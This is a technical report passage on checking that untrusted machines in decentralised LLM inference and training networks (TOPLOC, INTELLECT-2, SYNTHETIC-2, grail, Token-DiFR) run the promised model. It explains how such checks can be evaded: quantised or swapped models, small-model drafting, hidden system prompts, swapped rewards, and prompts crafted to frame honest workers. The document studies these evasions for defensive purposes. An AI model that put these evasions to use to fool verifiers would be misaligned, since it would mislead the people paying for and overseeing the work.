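Each layer of the model adds its output to a running vector. If the two numbers being added are almost equal and opposite, their leading digits cancel and the result is mostly rounding error. Suppose a machine that keeps three digits computes 1.23 − 1.22 and gets 0.01. If an earlier rounding error of less than 1% had turned the 1.22 into 1.23, the result would be zero. The same error in 1.23 + 1.22 would change the result by only about 0.4%, from 2.45 to 2.46.

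Ong and colleagues found that most errors in bf16 come from cancellations that leave an exact zero in one run but not in another. Zero has the lowest possible exponent, so the two exponents differ widely. They measured this effect by comparing exponents at the 2,048th generated token in 2,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Values compared in each answer | Exponents that matched | Exponents off by 100 or more |
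|---|---|---|
| Largest 64 | 99.2% | None in 128,000 |
| Largest 128 | 99.5% | 1 in 256,000 |
| All 4,096 | 91.5% | About 1 in 510 |

Keeping more values brings in more of the small, unreliable ones, but keeping fewer makes each swap at the cut-off more damaging because it affects a larger share of the list. Mantissa differences grew as answers got longer, but only moderately over 2,000 tokens.

### Tests on honest and dishonest workers

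Ong and colleagues first checked that honest workers pass on mixed hardware. They generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1. The worker and the validator each ran on an A100, on one RTX 4090 gaming card or on two 4090s with the model split between them. All nine pairings passed every time. The worst results for any fingerprint were 20 exponent mismatches, a mean mantissa difference of 6.3 steps and a median difference of 4.

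Honest fingerprints also passed in all nine pairings of three common attention kernels, the routines that compute how each token draws on earlier ones. However, the number of exponent mismatches came closer to the limit, reaching 28 in the worst case.

TOPLOC's test for a swapped model added Llama 3.1 70B and used each of the four models to check answers from all four. With 2,000 prompts and 2,048 generated tokens per prompt, every answer passed when checked by the model that generated it and failed when checked by any other.

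Another test gave the worker's model hidden system prompts. One was an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement when asked about health, another to avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty, and the shortest to praise tacos. The validator replayed the answers without the hidden prompt. A hidden state depends on all the text before it, so omitting the prompt changed the hidden states throughout the answer. TOPLOC rejected every altered run. The taco prompt came closest to passing, with at least 67 exponent mismatches. The limit is 38, and fingerprints from honest workers had at most 28.

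The precision test compared bf16 with fp32, a 32-bit format whose mantissa has 23 bits. For fp32, the validator allows up to 8 exponent mismatches, a mean mantissa difference of 256 and a median of 128, with both differences measured in the much smaller fp32 steps. Honest fp32 runs had mean differences of at most 181. When a worker claimed fp32 but used bf16, all 128 exponents could match, but the mean difference was at least 27,892. A validator using bf16 accepted fp32 work, but this doesn't harm the customer because the worker was more precise than promised.

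The replay is much faster than generation, but the reported speedups vary widely. The January paper put the speedup at up to 100 times, while the abstract that Ong and colleagues published at ICML in July 2025 has only "significantly faster". *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lists a verification time of 81 milliseconds for TOPLOC, against about 10 seconds to generate an answer with Llama 2 13B on an A100. Karvonen and colleagues give a much smaller advantage for prefill, of three to five times. Much of the gap is probably due to how busy the worker's server is. A server that generates one answer at a time leaves its GPU mostly idle, so a replay looks very fast by comparison. A busy server generates many answers at once and wastes much less of its GPU's capacity, so the speedup is smaller. Making the fingerprints adds little time in either case. *TensorCommitments*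 lists 141 milliseconds for the same 10-second job.

### What "100% accuracy" covers

The January paper reports 100% accuracy, with no false alarms or missed cheats. This result covers the models, prompts, kernels and GPUs described above, and the choice between bf16 and fp32. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the error statistics from these experiments, so it is unsurprising that the honest runs fall within them. The gap between 28 and 67 mismatches is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the chosen limits.

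TOPLOC raised no false alarms on 2,000 honest answers, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at a 95% confidence level. That would be low enough for the penalty schemes in the previous section, where a rate of 1% made deterrence impossible. But the prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat requests, and the answers ran to about 2,000 tokens. The result may not hold for much longer reasoning or for prompts chosen to cause trouble.

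The dishonest cases were also fairly easy to detect. The four models differ in size or were trained separately, and none is a lightly modified copy of another, so their hidden states are unlikely to match. Many open models already run in bf16, so a worker who wants to save money would drop from bf16 to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers rather than from fp32 to bf16.

In 2026, Baser and colleagues tested TOPLOC against subtler tampering and compared it with their own scheme. TOPLOC detected nearly all the taco prompts but only 82.6% of attacks overall, while theirs detected 96%. TOPLOC did worse when the attacker added noise to the model or swapped names or adjectives in the prompt. The researchers explain that such changes can leave the final hidden states nearly intact. They designed both the attacks and the competing scheme, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real workers would get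 away with cheating. The weakness is plausible, though, because TOPLOC checks only the last layer.

It is less clear how much this matters when a worker tampers with the model. The last hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, so if it barely changes, the probabilities barely change either. A swapped name in the prompt is more serious because it can lead to an answer about the wrong person. TOPLOC's validator replays that answer as written, without checking whether the model would have chosen those words. Both runs then process the same wrong words, which brings their hidden states closer together.

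### What can get past the check

Ong and colleagues describe several weaknesses. The most important for a paying customer is the difficulty of distinguishing bf16 from fp8, an 8-bit format that takes half the memory. In preliminary tests, they could tell the two apart only by a small margin, and they expect the distinction to be reliable only when the worker and validator use the same hardware and attention kernel. Requiring that match would remove much of TOPLOC's advantage over exact repetition.

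This problem arises because the same limits apply to everyone. In the exponent measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one of the 128 largest values differed on average, but the limit has to allow for the rare honest fingerprint with 28 mismatches. A worker that normally has almost no mismatches can therefore return considerably worse results and still pass. Ong and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each answer, based on how unstable the validator's own computation looks. Karvonen and colleagues later confirmed that the global threshold misses quantisation, although the fingerprints contain enough information to detect it.

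Ong and colleagues didn't test compression of the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that saves a model from reprocessing earlier tokens. The cache takes up most of the memory in long conversations, so a provider has a good reason to compress it and may do so without telling the customer.

TOPLOC might also miss slight fine-tuning. A provider that wants to add a bias might change the weights so little that the largest activations stay within the limits. A provider could also train a small model to imitate the last-layer activations of a large one. TOPLOC couldn't detect this because it doesn't check the earlier layers. The experiments don't show how difficult either attack would be.

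A customer could also cheat by searching for prompts that cause many cancellations early in the computation, so that errors build up over a long answer and an honest worker fails the check. In a network with slashing, an attacker could use such prompts to destroy a competitor's stake. The false alarm rate on ordinary prompts therefore isn't a reliable guide to how often honest workers will fail.

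Finally, TOPLOC can't detect the trick that workers used in grail, where a small model generates the text and the right model computes the hidden states for it. Tighter limits wouldn't help because the hidden states are genuine, so a validator needs a separate check on how the worker chose the tokens. Prime Intellect had to deal with this problem when it used TOPLOC for reinforcement learning later in 2025.

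Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints still remove the main financial reason to use a degraded model, because the worker has to run the correct one as well. This is true of memory, since a worker whose GPU can't hold the large model can't use the trick. But the worker still saves computation, though less than with an outright swap. Suppose the small model needs a tenth as much computation as the large one. With no check, a worker who swaps them saves 90%. If prefill is three to five times as fast as decode, making the fingerprints with the large model adds back 20% to 33% of the original computation, and the worker still saves 57% to 70%.

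## The checks used in INTELLECT-2 and SYNTHETIC-2

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in a live training run in April 2025, when it opened INTELLECT-2 to anyone with suitable GPUs. According to its launch post, a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards was enough to take part. The run started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Prime Intellect aimed to improve the model's maths and programming, and to teach it to keep to a length stated in the prompt.

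Fingerprints show that the right model processed a text, but a worker could still choose its own problems, stop early, have a small model write the answers or lie about the score. Prime Intellect therefore added several simpler checks.

### The path of a rollout

To join, a participant installed software that checked their machine's GPU, memory, storage and connection. The software sent these details to a discovery service and registered the machine's address on a blockchain ledger. The orchestrator, a central program that assigned work, checked for new entries and sent each machine a signed invitation. The machine then sent regular "heartbeat" messages and received its instructions in the replies. If it missed too many heartbeats, it was removed until it registered again.

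The worker then downloaded the current weights. The training cluster split each new version into pieces and sent them to relay servers, which passed on the first pieces while later ones were still arriving. The worker reassembled the file, hashed it and compared the hash with the training cluster's. This comparison protected honest workers, because a damaged copy would have made them fail the fingerprint check. If the hashes differed, the worker waited for the next version, since a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful.

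Next, the worker checked a central counter to see which training step still needed rollouts, and used a formula to determine which problems to attempt. The CPU made the fingerprints while the GPU generated the answers, so fingerprinting reduced throughput by only about 1%. The worker also scored the answers by comparing maths results with the known solutions or running programs against their tests.

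The worker uploaded the results as a file, and a ledger entry prompted the validators to check it. The trainer read the accepted files. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, a worker whose file the validators rejected faced slashing and removal from the pool. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) mentions only the removal. Neither account gives the size of the stake, so it isn't possible to tell whether the penalty outweighed the savings from cheating.

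### What stayed under central control

INTELLECT-2 was permissionless only for the workers. Prime Intellect ran the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers, the orchestrator and the discovery service.

Trusted validators made the system much simpler. Unlike EigenAI's system, it didn't need a committee to vote on disputed results. It also didn't need a way to catch validators who approved work without checking it. But workers had to trust Prime Intellect not to reject good files.

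Workers received the weights through relay servers because sharing them directly would have revealed workers' internet addresses to one another, and a worker could have used those addresses to attack others. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the central orchestrator and discovery service as a limitation, because a failure in either could stop the run. They planned to replace both with a peer-to-peer system.

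### The six checks

| Check | Condition for passing | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The worker's hidden states are close to the validator's | A different model or a changed prompt |
| End of text | The answer reaches the maximum length, or ends with an end-of-text token that had a probability above 0.1 | Answers cut short to save computation |
| Token probabilities | The chosen tokens' probabilities have one peak, near 1 | A small model that writes the text for the right model to fingerprint |
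| Assigned problems | The problems are the ones the formula gives | Workers who pick easy or familiar problems |
| Value bounds | Rewards and advantages lie within set limits | Absurd values |
| File format | The file has the expected structure and loads | Files that crash the trainer |

The fingerprint check mattered more in INTELLECT-2 than it would in some other training systems, because the trainer had no correction for text from an entirely different model and relied on the validators to keep it out. Reinforcement learning can correct for text generated by a different version of the model if the trainer has the probability that version gave each token. INTELLECT-2's trainer used its current model's probabilities instead, treating every rollout as if the current model had generated it. This did no visible harm when the weights were a few steps old.

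Jaghouar and colleagues write that the fingerprints reliably detect quantised models. This claim goes further than the TOPLOC paper, where bf16 and fp8 differed by only a small margin.

### Stopping early and borrowed text

A model ends its answer by generating a special end-of-text token. Without a check, a worker could add this token after a few hundred tokens and move on to the next problem. The 0.1 rule catches this because the right model would give the token a probability close to zero in the middle of an argument.

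The rule is only approximate. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 5% at some point, an honest worker will stop there one time in twenty, and the validator will reject the answer. This should be uncommon, since a model that has finished its answer is usually almost certain to stop. A dishonest worker can cut an answer short and still pass by stopping at the first point where the probability exceeds 10%. It can also write "The final answer is 7" after a few lines of reasoning, which makes the end-of-text token more likely.

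The check on token probabilities is meant to catch text written by a smaller model than the one the worker was supposed to run. The validator replays the answer through the correct model to get the probability that model assigned to each submitted token. Most words in ordinary text are easy to predict from the words before them, so in an honest answer most of these probabilities are near 1, and lower values are progressively rarer. A smaller model sometimes picks tokens to which the correct model assigns a very low probability, so the distribution for its answers has a second peak near 0.

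This check was Prime Intellect's first defence against generating an answer with a small model and fingerprinting it with a large one. It uses the whole answer, so it suits cases in which another model wrote everything. A planted sentence of ten tokens in an answer of 5,000 would hardly change the overall shape. Jaghouar and colleagues don't give a cut-off or an error rate for the check. A month after the run, Prime Intellect wrote in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) that its original method couldn't yet detect changes in sampling, including arbitrary text fed through the model.

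### Problems fixed by a formula

Each worker drew its problems from a set of 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming tasks, using a random number generator that started from this seed:

seed = worker's address × training step + number of submissions for this step

Suppose a worker's address is 7,001 (real addresses are far longer) and it has already submitted two files for step 40. Its seed is 7,001 × 40 + 2 = 280,042. The validator puts the same seed into the same generator and checks that the file contains the resulting problems. The worker can't redraw to get different problems, because the seed stays the same until it submits another file or the next step begins.

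However, the formula contains nothing secret, and workers in an open network create their own addresses. A worker could generate thousands of addresses, calculate which ones would receive easy problems in the coming steps, and register only those. Adding a random number that nobody knows until the step starts would prevent this.

### Rewards that nobody recomputed

Workers calculated their own rewards, and validators checked only that the values fell within bounds. Jaghouar and colleagues don't list any check in which a validator or the trainer rescores an answer.

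The limits on the total reward can't have been very tight, because it included a penalty for missing the requested length:

total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × difference between requested and actual length

The task reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no credit for a program that passed only some of its tests. Missing the target length lowered the total reward, so a correct answer that missed by 1,000 tokens earned 0.7, and a wrong answer of 32,000 tokens earned −9 when the prompt asked for 2,000. A range check wide enough to accept both of these correctly reported rewards would also accept many false ones.

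Even a tight range wouldn't stop a worker from swapping rewards. If a group has four answers of the requested length and only the first is correct, the honest rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. A saboteur could report 0, 1, 0, 0 instead. The wrong second answer would then get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct one −0.58, so the trainer would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer. The text, the fingerprints and the choice of problems would all be genuine, and every number would be within the normal range.

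This gap mainly helps saboteurs, since a worker who only wants to save money gains little from it beyond not having to run the tests. Closing it for maths problems would have taken little compute, because the validator only has to compare the final answer with the known solution. Programming tasks are harder because the validator would have to run a stranger's code.

The trainer recalculated one quantity that the workers could have supplied, the probability of each token. It did this because the values from vLLM, the program the workers used to run the model, were numerically unreliable.

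### Timing and results

Prime Intellect carried out two main experiments over two weeks, one with requested lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and the other with 2,000 to 10,000. Checking didn't delay either experiment. Validation usually took less than a minute, partly because the validators checked only random subsets of the data. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how large these subsets were. Some rollouts therefore reached the trainer without being replayed, so an occasional bad answer from a saboteur could get through.

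Sending out new weights took much longer, 14 minutes on average. In the experiment with longer answers, collecting enough validated rollouts for a batch took another 29 minutes, while each training step took about 21 minutes. The total delay of 43 minutes was about as long as two training steps, so the trainer could work almost without a break by using rollouts that were two steps old. The workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster.

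The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Benchmark | What it tests | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gain of 2.2 points on the 2024 papers is less than one extra problem. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. They say that training only on maths and code probably caused the drop in instruction following. The model also didn't learn to keep strictly to the requested length.

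Rewards on the training problems rose more clearly, but those figures came from the workers. The benchmark scores, which didn't depend on the workers' reports, are better evidence. They make it unlikely that bad rollouts seriously damaged the model's general ability, though a few could still have got through. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many files were rejected. They thank 18 contributors by name or online handle, at least one of them a co-author, so the run may not have been a very hostile test.

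Training also became unstable when workers had generated their rollouts honestly, which no check on the workers could have prevented. GRPO divides a token's current probability by its probability at the start of the training step. For tokens in a bad answer, the standard method puts no upper limit on this ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the ratio is 100, and that one token can have an enormous effect on the update. Capping the ratio at 4 made training much more stable, but the 32-billion-parameter models still grew less stable as training went on, and limiting the size of each update only delayed the problem.

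### Splitting one model across several machines

In June 2025 Prime Intellect invited strangers to help build SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset of worked answers to reasoning problems for use in later training. The best answers came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which is too large for most contributors' machines.

The network therefore divided the model into stages of consecutive layers. The first machine runs the text through its layers and sends the resulting hidden states to the next. The last machine chooses a token and sends it back to the first, and the cycle repeats. The orchestrator grouped machines that were close together and had similar speeds. One published configuration could run DeepSeek-R1 on a single machine with eight H200 GPUs or on two machines with eight A100s or H100s each.

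Splitting inference across a group of machines makes it harder to tell which one caused an error. If one machine in a group of five uses the wrong weights, the final hidden states will be wrong, but the other four shouldn't be penalised. TOPLOC v2, which Prime Intellect built for SYNTHETIC-2, starts by checking the last stage. Each stage depends on all the earlier ones, so if the final result is correct, the validator accepts the whole group's work. If it isn't, the validator replays the stages in order and compares each with its fingerprint. If stages 1 and 2 match but stage 3 doesn't, stages 4 and 5 will probably fail too, since they received bad input, but only machine 3 loses its reward because its stage was the first mismatch.

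The validator checks the final hidden states first and examines the individual stages only if that check fails. This applies the same idea as finding the first wrong step in a disputed training run to the layers of a model. It saves the validator work when every machine is honest, but it misses faults whose effect on the final hidden states is within TOPLOC's tolerance for rounding errors. A machine that quantises only its own fifth of the model will usually change those states less than one that quantises all of it, so it is more likely to pass.

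The last machine chooses the tokens, so it can change the text without changing the model. TOPLOC v2 added a way to check these choices by making the random part of sampling reproducible.

The SYNTHETIC-2 run lasted three days and produced four million answers. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 1,253 GPUs, including those in 49 machines with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each. Those 92 machines held 736 GPUs, or 59% of the total, so much of the hardware was data-centre grade, although the project was also open to gaming cards.

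Checking an answer took on average 25 times less computation than generating it, so a validator could replay everything with about 4% of the workers' computation, instead of the fifth to a third suggested by Karvonen and colleagues' figures. This ratio probably overstates the savings, because generation is unusually inefficient when machines have to exchange data over the internet for every token, whereas a validator can send a finished text through each stage once.

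### What 37 slashes can show

Prime Intellect reports that the run ended with 37 slashes, which it describes as a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 divided by four million.

If all 37 were false positives, the system caught no cheating in four million answers, either because nobody cheated or because it missed every case. If some of the 37 workers had cheated, the true false-positive rate is lower. The company didn't explain in the release how it determined who was honest.

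The figure doesn't measure undetected cheating in either case. A fake answer that passes looks the same as an honest one in the results, so it is counted among the four million and doesn't worsen the reported rate. The table shows what would have happened if different numbers of fakes had passed and all 37 slashes had penalised honest workers.

| Fake answers that passed | Share of fakes missed | Reported rate | True false positive rate |
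|---|---|---|---|
| None | No fakes to miss | 0.000925% | 0.000925% |
| 40,000 | 100% | 0.000925% | 0.000934% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 0.000925% | 0.00103% |

To measure how often the validators miss cheats, the company would have to submit answers it knew were fake and count how many the validators caught. If it submitted 300 and the validators caught them all, it could say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 1% of that kind of cheat, but other kinds would need their own tests.

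The figure is an encouraging but inexact measure of false alarms. A slash may have applied to a file with many answers, and if the validators checked only a sample, as in INTELLECT-2, the unchecked answers should be left out of the calculation. Even if these two effects together made the true rate a hundred times higher, it would still be under 0.1%, well below the 1% at which penalties stopped working in Lin and Zhang's example.

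The risk looks larger from a worker's point of view. SYNTHETIC-2 had 92 data-centre machines and 517 other GPUs, so at most 609 machines took part. If the 37 slashes hit 37 different machines, at least 6% of the machines were penalised within three days. Workers could tolerate that if a slash cost them the reward for one job, but not if it cost them a large deposit.

### Back to a single cluster

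When Prime Intellect released the dataset, it said its next step would be another distributed reinforcement learning run. But it trained its next INTELLECT model on a single cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, trained over two months on 512 H200 GPUs in 64 machines connected by InfiniBand, a fast network for data centres. The cluster both generated the rollouts and computed the updates. The paper's description of the training set-up doesn't mention strangers' machines or validators to check them.

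Prime Intellect's announcement of the model, *INTELLECT-3*, doesn't explain the change, but the model's size suggests one reason. Its 106 billion parameters take up about 212 GB at 16-bit precision. At the average speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts, sending them to the workers would take 48 minutes, compared with 14 for INTELLECT-2.

On a fast network, the trainer can also replace a model's weights while the model is generating an answer. Senghaas and colleagues did this because some answers ran to tens of thousands of tokens, and waiting for the slowest ones would have left GPUs idle. A single answer could therefore come from several successive versions of the model. An ordinary TOPLOC replay assumes that one set of weights produced the whole text. To check an answer produced by several versions, a validator would need all of them and a record of where each switch happened.

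The tasks had also become more demanding. In some, the model spent up to 200 turns running commands and editing files in a software project. INTELLECT-2's workers had run simple programs on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues had warned that harder programming tasks would need stronger isolation. For INTELLECT-3, the company ran the code in its own sandboxes, with more than 4,000 running at a time for the programming problems. As a result, no outsider reported the test results.

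Outside machines contributed at most indirectly to INTELLECT-3. The model's programming problems drew heavily on SYNTHETIC-2, but the company had collected or written that dataset's tasks, and the outside machines had supplied the answers. The two main sources for the first stage of INTELLECT-3's training on worked examples were datasets from other organisations.

A later version, INTELLECT-3.1, was trained further with reinforcement learning, using the same software. The introduction to its model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3.1*, doesn't name the hardware, so the source of its rollouts is less certain. But Prime Intellect's blog announcements up to June 2026 include no new run open to outside contributors after SYNTHETIC-2.

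Prime Intellect had turned to selling the same kind of work as a service. In its Hosted Training product, the company manages the trainer, the rollouts and the transfer of weights between them, and the customer supplies the tasks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that these jobs run on a managed cloud cluster. Prime Intellect has also run an exchange for rented computing power since 2024, so some of the GPUs may belong to other companies, but renting from a supplier is different from letting anyone connect a machine.

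By October 2026, Prime Intellect was also selling inference. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a software project that used more than 200 billion tokens from the company's service for running GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The same month, Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, grouped the company with the "neoclouds", newer cloud firms that help developers run open models, and put its valuation at $1 billion.

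## Checking that the tokens were really sampled from the model

A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed a text, but not that the model generated it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) therefore describes fingerprints as proofs of "reconstructability".

Workers exploited this gap in grail, a network that ran on Bittensor, a blockchain system that pays people for AI work. They wrote answers with a smaller model or planted hints in the opening tokens. Templar Research responded by testing the probability that the correct model assigns to the workers' tokens.

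A stricter method fixes the random draws in advance, so at nearly every position only one token is correct. Prime Intellect used a version of this method for SYNTHETIC-2 in the summer of 2025 and promised a paper on it. In November, Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR, a method of this kind, with code and measured error rates.

### grail's four-byte sketches

grail kept a fingerprint check but made the fingerprint smaller than TOPLOC's. At each position the validator asks about, the worker takes the 32 largest values in the hidden state and sorts each into a numbered bucket from −15 to 15, according to its sign and size. The buckets are wider for larger values, so a small rounding error seldom moves a value into another bucket. The worker then multiplies each bucket number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and adds up the results. The total, called a sketch, takes 4 bytes,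 compared with about 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC. The worker and the validator derive the coefficients from the same shared random source.

Here is a sketch made from three values instead of 32:

| Bucket | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 480 |
| −9 | −100 | 900 |
| 7 | 25 | 175 |
| | **Sketch** | **1,555** |

The validator computes its own sketch and accepts the worker's if the two differ by no more than 50. It allows somewhat more at later positions, where rounding differences have built up. If the third value falls into bucket 8 on the validator's machine, the validator gets 1,580, and the difference of 25 is acceptable. If the second value falls into bucket −8 instead, the validator gets 1,455, and the difference of 100 is too large for an early position. Honest workers therefore pass only because such shifts are rare. Templar Research says false alarms are "essentially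 nonexistent" but doesn't give a count.

To keep the cost down, the validator examines only a sample of workers and rollouts, and 16 positions in each rollout.

### Is the sketch as secure as 148 bits?

Templar Research puts the security of the sketches at 148 bits, meaning that a worker who guessed would succeed once in 2¹⁴⁸ attempts. A sketch can be any whole number from −60,960 to 60,960 (32 × 15 × 127), which gives 121,921 possible values. The validator allows a difference of up to 100 in either direction, so it accepts 201 of them. A guess therefore has a 0.16% chance of passing at one position, and the chance of passing at 16 positions in a row is about one in 2¹⁴⁸.

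This assumes that every sketch is equally likely, but a sum of 32 random terms clusters near zero because positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so a forger's best guess is always zero. To reach 60,960, all 32 values would have to be in the outermost buckets and all 32 coefficients at their limits, with matching signs.

The following estimate is this report's own, not Templar Research's. The coefficients have a standard deviation of about 74. If a typical bucket number is 10, each product has a standard deviation of about 740, and the sum of 32 products has one of about 740 × √32, or roughly 4,200. If the sum follows a bell curve, it falls within 100 of zero about 1.9% of the time. The chance of sixteen correct guesses is then about one in 2⁹¹, which gives 91 bits of security instead of 148. A typical bucket number of 5 would give about 75 bits, and 15 would give about 100.

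Guessing is also hopeless at 91 bits, especially since every attempt requires a submission and a failed one leads to a ban. The error matters more for Templar Research's comparison with the 128-bit standard in cryptography. Both figures apply to a worker that knows nothing about the hidden states. A worker running a quantised copy of the right model starts with nearly the right values, and its chance of passing depends on how many of them change buckets. A worker that runs the right model over somebody else's text doesn't need to guess.

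### Tests on the tokens' probabilities

Grail's validators, like INTELLECT-2's, examine the probabilities that the right model gives to the tokens of an answer. Templar Research tried several measures of how these probabilities are distributed and found most too noisy or too dependent on the prompt. The most useful was the 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the probabilities fall below. The median also helped in harder cases.

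A low percentile works well because even a poor model gets most tokens right. Suppose the 10th percentile of the token probabilities in an honest answer is 0.4. A smaller model writes another answer, and the right model assigns probabilities below 0.01 to an eighth of its tokens. The 10th percentile then drops below 0.01, although the median could still be close to 1.

The validator also applies the test to the beginning of the answer alone, because ten planted tokens are hard to detect in a long answer but make up a fifth of its first 50 tokens.

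An honest worker sometimes draws several unlikely tokens, so grail doesn't penalise a single failure of this test. It bans a worker only if a significant fraction of the worker's sampled rollouts fail within one six-minute window. A failed sketch leads to an immediate ban. Either ban lasts about two hours.

grail's validators also recompute the reward for each rollout they check. This closes the gap that let INTELLECT-2's workers report any reward within the permitted range.

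### Delays and rewards in grail

In INTELLECT-2, the trainer read only files that the validators had accepted. In grail-v0, the trainer uses rollouts that workers generated in the previous window while the validators are still checking them, so a bad rollout can affect the model before anyone catches it. To limit this risk, the trainer takes rollouts only from workers with a good record. Templar Research says that a trusted worker who turned dishonest could affect only one window of training, and that this didn't destabilise the model in its experiments. A saboteur could still earn a good record and then submit bad rollouts for one window.

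The reward rule is meant to stop people from splitting one operation across many identities. A worker's weight, which determines its pay, is proportional to the fourth power of its share of the valid rollouts. If a worker splits its output equally between two identities, each gets (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 of the original weight, so together they get 1/8.

The same fourth-power rule heavily favours large operations. One A100 with the standard software produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the top worker produced more than 7,000. That was 55 times as many, which gave the top worker about nine million times the weight. The owner of a single GPU could join the network but would earn almost nothing.

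The fourth-power rule also makes cheating more profitable, because a worker who doubles its output gets 16 times the weight. Suppose a worker with a small share of the network doubles its output by cheating until the validators catch it, then loses its pay for that window and is banned for two hours (20 windows). By a rough calculation, a 5% chance of detection per window would make cheating unprofitable if pay were proportional to output, but under the fourth-power rule the chance must be about 42%. Doubling is realistic, because a worker could save more than half of the computation by generating tokens with a small model and using the large one only for prefill.

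Over 100 windows, the network trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on maths solutions that workers generated. The model's success rate on the first attempt rose from about 3% to 41%, on both the training problems and a held-out validation set. On separate benchmarks, it rose from 12.7% to 47.6% on MATH and from 57.9% to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format, since 3% is a very low starting point for a model that already solved more than half of GSM8K. A conventional run with similar settings and no outside workers produced almost the same learning curve. This suggests that cheating didn't do much damage, though it may still have been common.

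*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later version of grail that trained 7-billion-parameter models. The trainer sent workers only the weights that had changed, about 108 MB per update instead of 14 GB. Scores rose by about 50 percentage points on both maths and programming problems. The paper repeats the figure of 148 bits and says that the sketches prevent workers from submitting rollouts generated with a modified model. Cheating in grail's early deployment had already shown that sketches alone can't prevent this. Covenant AI, which ran the network, withdrew from Bittensor in April 2026, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*.

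### Fixing the random draws in advance

The test on probabilities has to accept any token that the right model might plausibly have chosen. If three tokens are reasonable at some position, the worker can pick the one it prefers instead of drawing one at random, and the test won't detect this. A shared sampling seed removes most of this freedom, because the seed and the model's scores together determine the token.

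Token-DiFR is designed for Gumbel-Max sampling, the method used in vLLM and many other serving programs. The program first draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. About 95% of the draws lie between −1.3 and 3.7. It then computes

score = logit + temperature × noise

and takes the token with the highest score. With this particular distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. The output is as random as with any other sampling method, but anyone who has the seed can regenerate the noise.

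To check an answer, the validator replays it with the right model, adds the same noise to the logits and finds the token with the highest score at each position. It then computes a margin:

margin = score of the validator's token − score of the worker's token

The margin is zero if the tokens match. Suppose only three words are possible at some position, the temperature is 1, and the validator gets these numbers:

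| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise | Score | Margin if the worker submits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| therefore | 5.0 | 63% | 0.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| so | 4.2 | 28% | 1.6 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| but | 3.1 | 9% | −0.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The validator expects "therefore", but an honest worker might submit "so" because the two scores are nearly tied and small rounding differences can reverse their order. For example, if the worker's logits were 4.95 for "therefore" and 4.3 for "so", its scores would be 5.85 and 5.9. The margin of 0.1 therefore indicates only a small discrepancy. Rounding would have to shift the scores by more than 3 to produce "but", which hardly ever happens. A test based on probabilities alone would still accept "but", because its probability is 9%.

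Sampling programs usually discard unlikely tokens before drawing. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the program kept only the most likely tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of 50. If the worker submits a token that the validator has discarded, the margin is infinite. This can also happen to honest workers, because rounding can push a token across the cut-off. It affected about one token in 2,500 for Llama 3.1 8B. The validator caps each margin before averaging so that a single infinite margin doesn't decide the result.

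### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million generated tokens for most set-ups. They report that over 98% of an honest worker's tokens exactly match the validator's, but their detailed results show lower rates for one model. About 99% of tokens matched for the two 8-billion-parameter models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, 95% to 98% matched when the worker's GPUs or software differed from the validator's.

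Most tokens match even when the worker uses the wrong seed or a quantised model, because at most positions one token is far more likely than the rest. With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, depending on the model. With weights quantised to 4 bits, 92% or 93% matched. The validator therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens. In 300 tokens, an honest worker with a 98% match rate would produce about 6 mismatches, while a worker using a 4-bit model with a 93% match rate would produce about 21.

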